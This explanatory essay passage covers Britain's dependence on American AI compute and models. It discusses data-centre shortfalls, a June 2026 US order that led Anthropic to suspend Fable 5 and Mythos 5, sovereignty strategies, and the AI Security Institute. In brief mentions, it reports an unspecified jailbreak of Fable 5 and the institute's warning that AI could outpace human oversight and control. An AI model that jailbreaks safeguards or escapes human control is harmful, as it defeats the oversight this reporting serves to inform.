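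The 1.8 gigawatt figure comes from an annex to the UK government's compute plan, which attributes it to the consultancy McKinsey and dates it to 2024. The institute gives no separate source for the 3%. If 1.8 gigawatts is 3%, the world total is about 60 gigawatts.

A fair comparison might make Britain look worse. On Epoch AI's measure, all countries other than America and China together account for 10%, so Britain's share could easily be less than 3%.

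Lighthouse Reports (2025) found that Larry Ellison, who founded the American technology company Oracle, gave the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and has pledged another $218 million since. New Statesman puts the total at at least £257 million. Oracle rents out data centres and has earned £1.1 billion from the British public sector since the start of 2022, so it could profit if the government took the institute's advice to build and use AI quickly. Lighthouse Reports and a partner interviewed 29 current and former institute staff, most anonymously, and some described the institute as a sales operation for Oracle in the poorer countries where it works. Agência Pública reported that the institute's chief policy strategist said there was "no conflict of interest" and that donations were ringfenced.

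The institute's funding is a better reason to question its advice than to question its figures. The figures come from the government, McKinsey and Epoch AI. Two of them are badly matched, but the mismatch may make Britain look stronger than it is, which would be an unlikely way to persuade it to buy data centres.

### How dependent Britain is

Britain now has about 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. The government said in 2025 that it would need at least 6 gigawatts of capacity suitable for AI by 2030. Computer Weekly expects Britain to have 4.9 gigawatts of all kinds by then, so the shortfall in AI capacity will probably exceed 1.1 gigawatts.

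The main obstacle is electricity. The Tony Blair Institute calculated that British industry paid four times as much for power as American industry. A year later, *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) put the figure at three times and noted that some data-centre projects face a 15-year wait to connect to the grid. It also found that 80% of operating capacity is in London.

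More data centres would not by themselves make Britain independent, because an American company can own a data centre in Slough and fill it with American chips. The company would also have to obey the Cloud Act, an American law that lets investigators demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told Parliament in March 2026 that his department had made no central assessment of what the act means for British government data, Computer Weekly reported.

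Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each took 30 to 40% of customers' spending on cloud services. The state paid Oracle, a smaller supplier, £1.1 billion, although some of that was for databases and other software. A government department that leaves one of these companies has to move its data and rewrite some of its programs, and it would probably switch to another American company.

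Britain has produced leading AI companies, but foreign firms have bought them. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that now leads its AI research. Two years later the Japanese group SoftBank bought Arm, whose chip designs Kendall cited as proof that Britain can compete in hardware. The jobs and researchers stayed in Britain. DeepMind is still in London, and David Silver, one of its best-known scientists, has founded a new British company, Ineffable Intelligence. But Google, which is based in California, decides when DeepMind releases a model and to whom.

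Britain is strongest, and also most exposed, in its access to frontier models. Its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models for the government, was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. But British firms and hospitals use American models as ordinary customers, and they learned in June 2026 that Washington could quickly end their access.

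### The nineteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the American government sent the company an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", according to a company statement quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

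The US government cited national security but gave no details. Malay Mail (2026) reported that Anthropic understood officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't single out foreign users. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) stresses that the order did not require a general shutdown.

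Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Trump administration, in which Britain and its companies had no part. Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026) reports that the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, and Martin's *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026) calls the order a major escalation.

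Two weeks later, in a letter dated 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers but didn't mention any change for Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after talks about limiting the models' use in cyberattacks, according to MeriTalk, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported.

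The immediate damage to British customers was probably small. They lost two models for 19 days, but Anthropic's older models and other American companies' models kept working. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it. A similar order a year after a model's release could stop a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud checks.

The terms of the order are more worrying than its effects. As Anthropic described them, they treated British and Chinese users alike. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality, and it may be able to next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If companies build those controls, a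 future order could cut off Britons and leave Americans connected. Washington would find that order much easier to keep in place, because no American customers would be complaining.

### What British governments have done about it

Sovereign AI means a country's control over the AI it depends on. For some countries, Kendall said, this means owning everything from power stations to applications. She wanted Britain to reduce its dependence where that mattered most, and to become so useful to other countries that they would hesitate to cut it off.

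| Measure | Date | Sum | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | £1 billion for compute | Data-centre capacity is behind the 2030 target |
| Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States | September 2025 | About £31 billion promised by American companies | A promise of private investment, not public money already spent |
| Sovereign AI fund | April 2026 | £500 million | Investments in Callosum and Ineffable Intelligence within two weeks |
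| AI Hardware Plan | Promised for June 2026 | £100 million for a related research programme | Too early to judge |
| Burnham government's Budget | November 2026 | £500 million for testing and cyber defence | Too early to judge |

The Action Plan from Keir Starmer's government aimed to increase public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and created AI Growth Zones, where data centres are supposed to get planning permission and power faster. Sifted's *UK needs ‘urgent’ AI overhaul to compete, Blair Institute warns* (2025) gives the £1 billion figure and reports that British technology leaders were already complaining about too little investment in infrastructure. By July 2025, planning and infrastructure decisions were still outstanding at Culham, the first zone, and the Tony Blair Institute could not tell who was responsible for them. A year later, Cavanaugh and Singer wrote that thousands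 of jobs and billions of pounds promised to north-east England had not arrived.

The largest investment figures are the least certain. City AM questioned whether some of the government's headline figures were "phantom funding", and reported Narayan's reply that they would inevitably include projects still taking shape. That fairly describes how companies build data centres, but it also means that ministers can announce an investment years before anyone can use it.

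The Sovereign AI fund is smaller and easier to check. Kendall launched it on 16 April at Wayve, a British self-driving company (*Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI*). Companies it supports can get free time on Britain's largest public supercomputers and visa decisions within one working day, and the Ministry of Defence has set aside £400 million to buy British innovations, including AI. The fund could help a start-up that needs computers and a first customer, but it is too small to make Britain a frontier developer. The Tony Blair Institute said in 2025 that some new models already cost more than $1 billion to train, which is more than the whole fund.

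Under the hardware plan, Kendall hoped Britain could win 5% of the world market for AI chips, which she expected to reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s. Achieving that ambition would bring in $50 billion a year. The £100 million in the table belongs to ARIA, the government's agency for high-risk research. Half of it pays for a laboratory where start-ups can prove that their chips work.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and abolished Kendall's department. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* (2026) reports that its duties went to the business and culture departments and that Narayan works from the Cabinet Office. Narayan attends Cabinet and leads an AI Taskforce chaired by the scientist Lord Vallance. The UK government describes the taskforce's remit as improving public services and raising growth. An article in Tech Policy Press suggested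 that Burnham might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to control it.

Burnham changed course in November, after a cyberattack forced the work and pensions department to take services offline. He told MPs there was evidence that AI had helped the attackers, and he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* cites £500 million in the Budget for AI-powered cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Most of this money is for protection against what AI can do now, whoever built it, whereas Kendall's separate fund of the same size went to British companies that might one day replace foreign ones.

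### Building a British frontier model

Britain could try to train its own frontier model. The best argument for this, which emerged in June 2026, is that no foreign government can switch off a model that Britain owns and runs on its own computers. Britain has the researchers, as DeepMind shows.

Cost is the main objection to Britain competing at the frontier of AI. The Tony Blair Institute expects some models to cost as much as $100 billion to train by 2030, and says Britain lacks the money, land and energy to compete. Britain would also have to spend such sums repeatedly, because a model stays near the frontier for only a few months.

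A cheaper version would start from someone else's open-weight model. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that Tom Ough, a writer at UnHerd, thinks Britain could narrow the gap with America and China if it did this and "massively expanded its data-centre capacity". The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, which will worry people who fear hidden flaws or want to keep Chinese technology out of government. But once Britain has downloaded a model, neither Washington nor Beijing can take it away. The model would be some months behind the best American ones, and would fall further behind if Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, but it would often be good enough as an emergency replacement for an American model.

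### Specialising in parts of the supply chain

The Netherlands trains no frontier models, but every maker of the most advanced chips needs ASML's machines. Kendall wanted Britain to become a similar "keystone". She listed five young companies, Fractile, Olix, Lumai, Optalysys and Salience Labs, and argued that newcomers have a chance to compete because AI now needs different hardware for different tasks. Cavanaugh and Singer add that such companies would give Britain something to offer America and China in return for access to their models.

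ASML has bargaining power because its customers can't buy the machines elsewhere. None of the British companies is in that position yet. Even if one succeeds, Nvidia or another foreign company might try to buy it, as SoftBank bought Arm. Ministers can now block a takeover on national security grounds, but founders and investors who expect the government to stop them selling may build their companies abroad.

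The strategy is a reasonable gamble at its present price of a few hundred million pounds, because it could produce a profitable industry even if it never gave Britain leverage. But it won't protect Britain for years, and ministers who rely on it in the meantime would have nothing to bargain with if Washington issued another order.

### Pooling resources with other middle powers

Middle powers are countries rich enough to matter in AI but too small to compete alone with America or China. *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026), from the foreign-policy institute Chatham House, recommends sovereignty "by coalition" over "hopeless attempts at autarky". Dozens of governments need similar public software and worry about the same suppliers. Britain has already helped some of them by accident, when friendly countries copied and adapted the code behind the gov.uk website.

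Kendall mentioned partnerships with Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and proposed joint investment modelled on a 13-country quantum technology group. The sums so far are tiny. The joint quantum project with Germany is worth £6 million.

A coalition would struggle to match the great powers in compute. According to 2025 figures, all the countries other than America and China had about 10% of the world's AI supercomputers between them. Even if all of them joined, including the Gulf states, they would have less compute than China. They would also have to agree on where to put the machines and who could use them in a shortage.

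Britain and its partners could do more with rules and purchasing. If ten governments demanded the right to move their data to another supplier, a cloud company would find it harder to refuse than if Britain asked alone. But Britain's most obvious partners are in the European Union, whose rules on cloud services may conflict with American ones. CITP, a British trade-policy research centre, warns that if Britain aligns with neither side, companies could have to comply with two sets of rules. It suggests that Britain follow European rules on matters such as switching suppliers but stay free to set its own policy on sovereignty and procurement.

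### Staying close to Washington

Britain could also accept that it depends on America and try to be a favoured customer. America has most of the world's AI compute, and its companies are willing to pay for British data centres. The AI Security Institute's early look at Mythos suggests that trust can bring privileges. Kendall said that "stronger nations make for better allies" and insisted that her plans would not weaken the relationship.

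Researchers at Brookings, an American think tank, argued in 2026 that no country can separate itself entirely from AI's global supply chain. The Tony Blair Institute said the same that year and called "AI isolationist policies" a mistake for most countries, according to its press release. Britain couldn't replace American chips and models within a few years.

The June order is a serious objection. The commerce secretary judged Anthropic's models by their alignment with American interests, and the order made no public allowance for allies. Britain might negotiate a promise of access, perhaps in return for the AI Security Institute's testing work. A future president could break that promise, but would at least have to do so openly.

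### Concentrating on adoption

The Tony Blair Institute would have Britain leave the training of AI models to others and use AI in hospitals, schools, government and business. It argues that most of the economic gain comes from this use. A model that saves a nurse an hour of paperwork a day saves the same hour whether it is British or American. Adopting AI also costs less than building a frontier laboratory, and its benefits don't depend on winning the AI race.

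But adoption makes dependence worse. The events of June would have barely affected a Britain that used little AI, but they would have caused an emergency in one that ran its tax offices and ambulance services on American models. The institute recognises this and wants enough computing capacity in Britain to handle sensitive data and keep essential services going. It would use foreign data centres for much of the rest. But a domestic data centre doesn't help if the government loses the right to use the model running in it.

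Adoption is still the most promising of the five strategies, provided that public bodies buy AI on terms that let them change supplier. A hospital could design its software to work with two companies' models, keep an open-weight model ready on a British computer, and practise switching between them. These precautions would be much cheaper than a national laboratory, and would also protect against a Chinese cyberattack, a bankruptcy or a sudden price rise. The other strategies can complement adoption, but adoption addresses the problem Britain has already had.

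### What the pressure did to safety policy

Britain took an unusually strong early interest in the dangers of AI. In November 2023 it held the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and set up the AI Safety Institute. The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

In February 2025, the month after Trump returned to office, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain and the United States refused. The British government said the text wasn't practical enough about global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Three days later, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks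 and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The same month, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the promised AI bill to align with Washington.

Britain had its own reasons for at least some of this. The Paris text said little about catastrophic risks, so people who worried about those risks could also have opposed it. But the timing and the report about the bill suggest that ministers didn't want to annoy an American government that disliked AI regulation. If so, the pressure on British safety policy came mainly from the American government and American companies, and much less from China.

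The bill is the biggest loss. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan promised in October 2026 to "legislate wherever necessary". He compared the moment to 1833, when Parliament created factory inspectors because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. But the comparison is also a weak one for him, because those inspectors had laws to enforce. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told ITPro that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A few days earlier, Breese (2026) had reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government couldn't agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

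The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October, would make essential services such as water and energy companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also bring data centres under the rules. The bill would therefore do more to help the victims of dangerous AI than to restrain the companies that make it.

Ministers have also ruled out a pause. Kendall said in April that pausing would be a "double betrayal" of British talent and interests, because other countries would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. Her argument is sound against a pause by Britain alone, which would hardly slow frontier AI development. It doesn't apply to an international pause or the kind of pacing Amodei proposed, since both would bind the countries Kendall feared.

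### Testing as a source of influence

The institute's change of name seems to have done less harm than its critics might have expected. It now has more than 100 technical experts and has continued to test whether people can keep control of advanced AI. When Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos could discover new software vulnerabilities, the institute confirmed the claim. It has also measured how far Chinese open-weight models trail American ones on cyber tasks, and tracked the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete alone. It found that this length had been doubling every eight months but by February was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

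On 29 November the institute's leaders sent Burnham a letter, which the government published the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that on the current course, AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They found no reliable evidence that present safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. The letter is strong evidence that the institute has not given up on safety for the sake of national security.

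The institute's expertise clearly influenced its own government. Burnham had come to office with little interest in AI, and he quoted the letter to MPs when he announced his new policy. Chatham House and others think the institute also gives Britain influence abroad that "capital cannot buy". Britain chairs an international network of similar institutes and organised the International AI Safety Report. Cavanaugh and Singer add that a British industry for checking AI systems, with more than 12,500 workers, has grown up around the institute. They may give the institute too much credit, since companies would pay for some of that work anyway.

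However, the institute can test only what companies let it test. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so governments may learn late what those models can do. According to Inc. Russia, the institute made this point in its November letter and admitted that much of its evidence on automated research came from the developers' own assessments. It plans to propose standards for monitoring and risk management, but they will be voluntary. The institute also has a reason to be tactful because it depends on companies for access, although the letter was blunt.

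Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider "making transparency a condition of operating here". This would give the institute a legal right to the access that companies now grant voluntarily. But a company might respond by releasing its models late in Britain, or not at all, and Britain needs the models more than the company needs British customers. The European Union has more bargaining power because its market is several times larger. Britain could reduce the risk by requiring only the access that the leading companies already give, so that the law would mainly stop them from withdrawing it.

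Burnham has chosen diplomacy for now. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles:

- People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and step in.
- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks.
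- AI should serve science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

China and the United States both belong to the G20, so Britain would be talking to the two governments that matter most. Robert Booth of the Guardian, quoted by The Week, compared Britain's hopes with Harold Macmillan's role as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev. But Washington and Beijing already have their own channel, and Trump has rejected most limits on AI. Britain's best contribution may be technical. If the two governments want to verify each other's safety tests, they will need methods that both trust, and the institute knows as much about such methods as almost anyone.

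Burnham admitted to MPs that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The institute thinks AI could substantially speed up its own development before then, and has promised to publish its draft standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this December.
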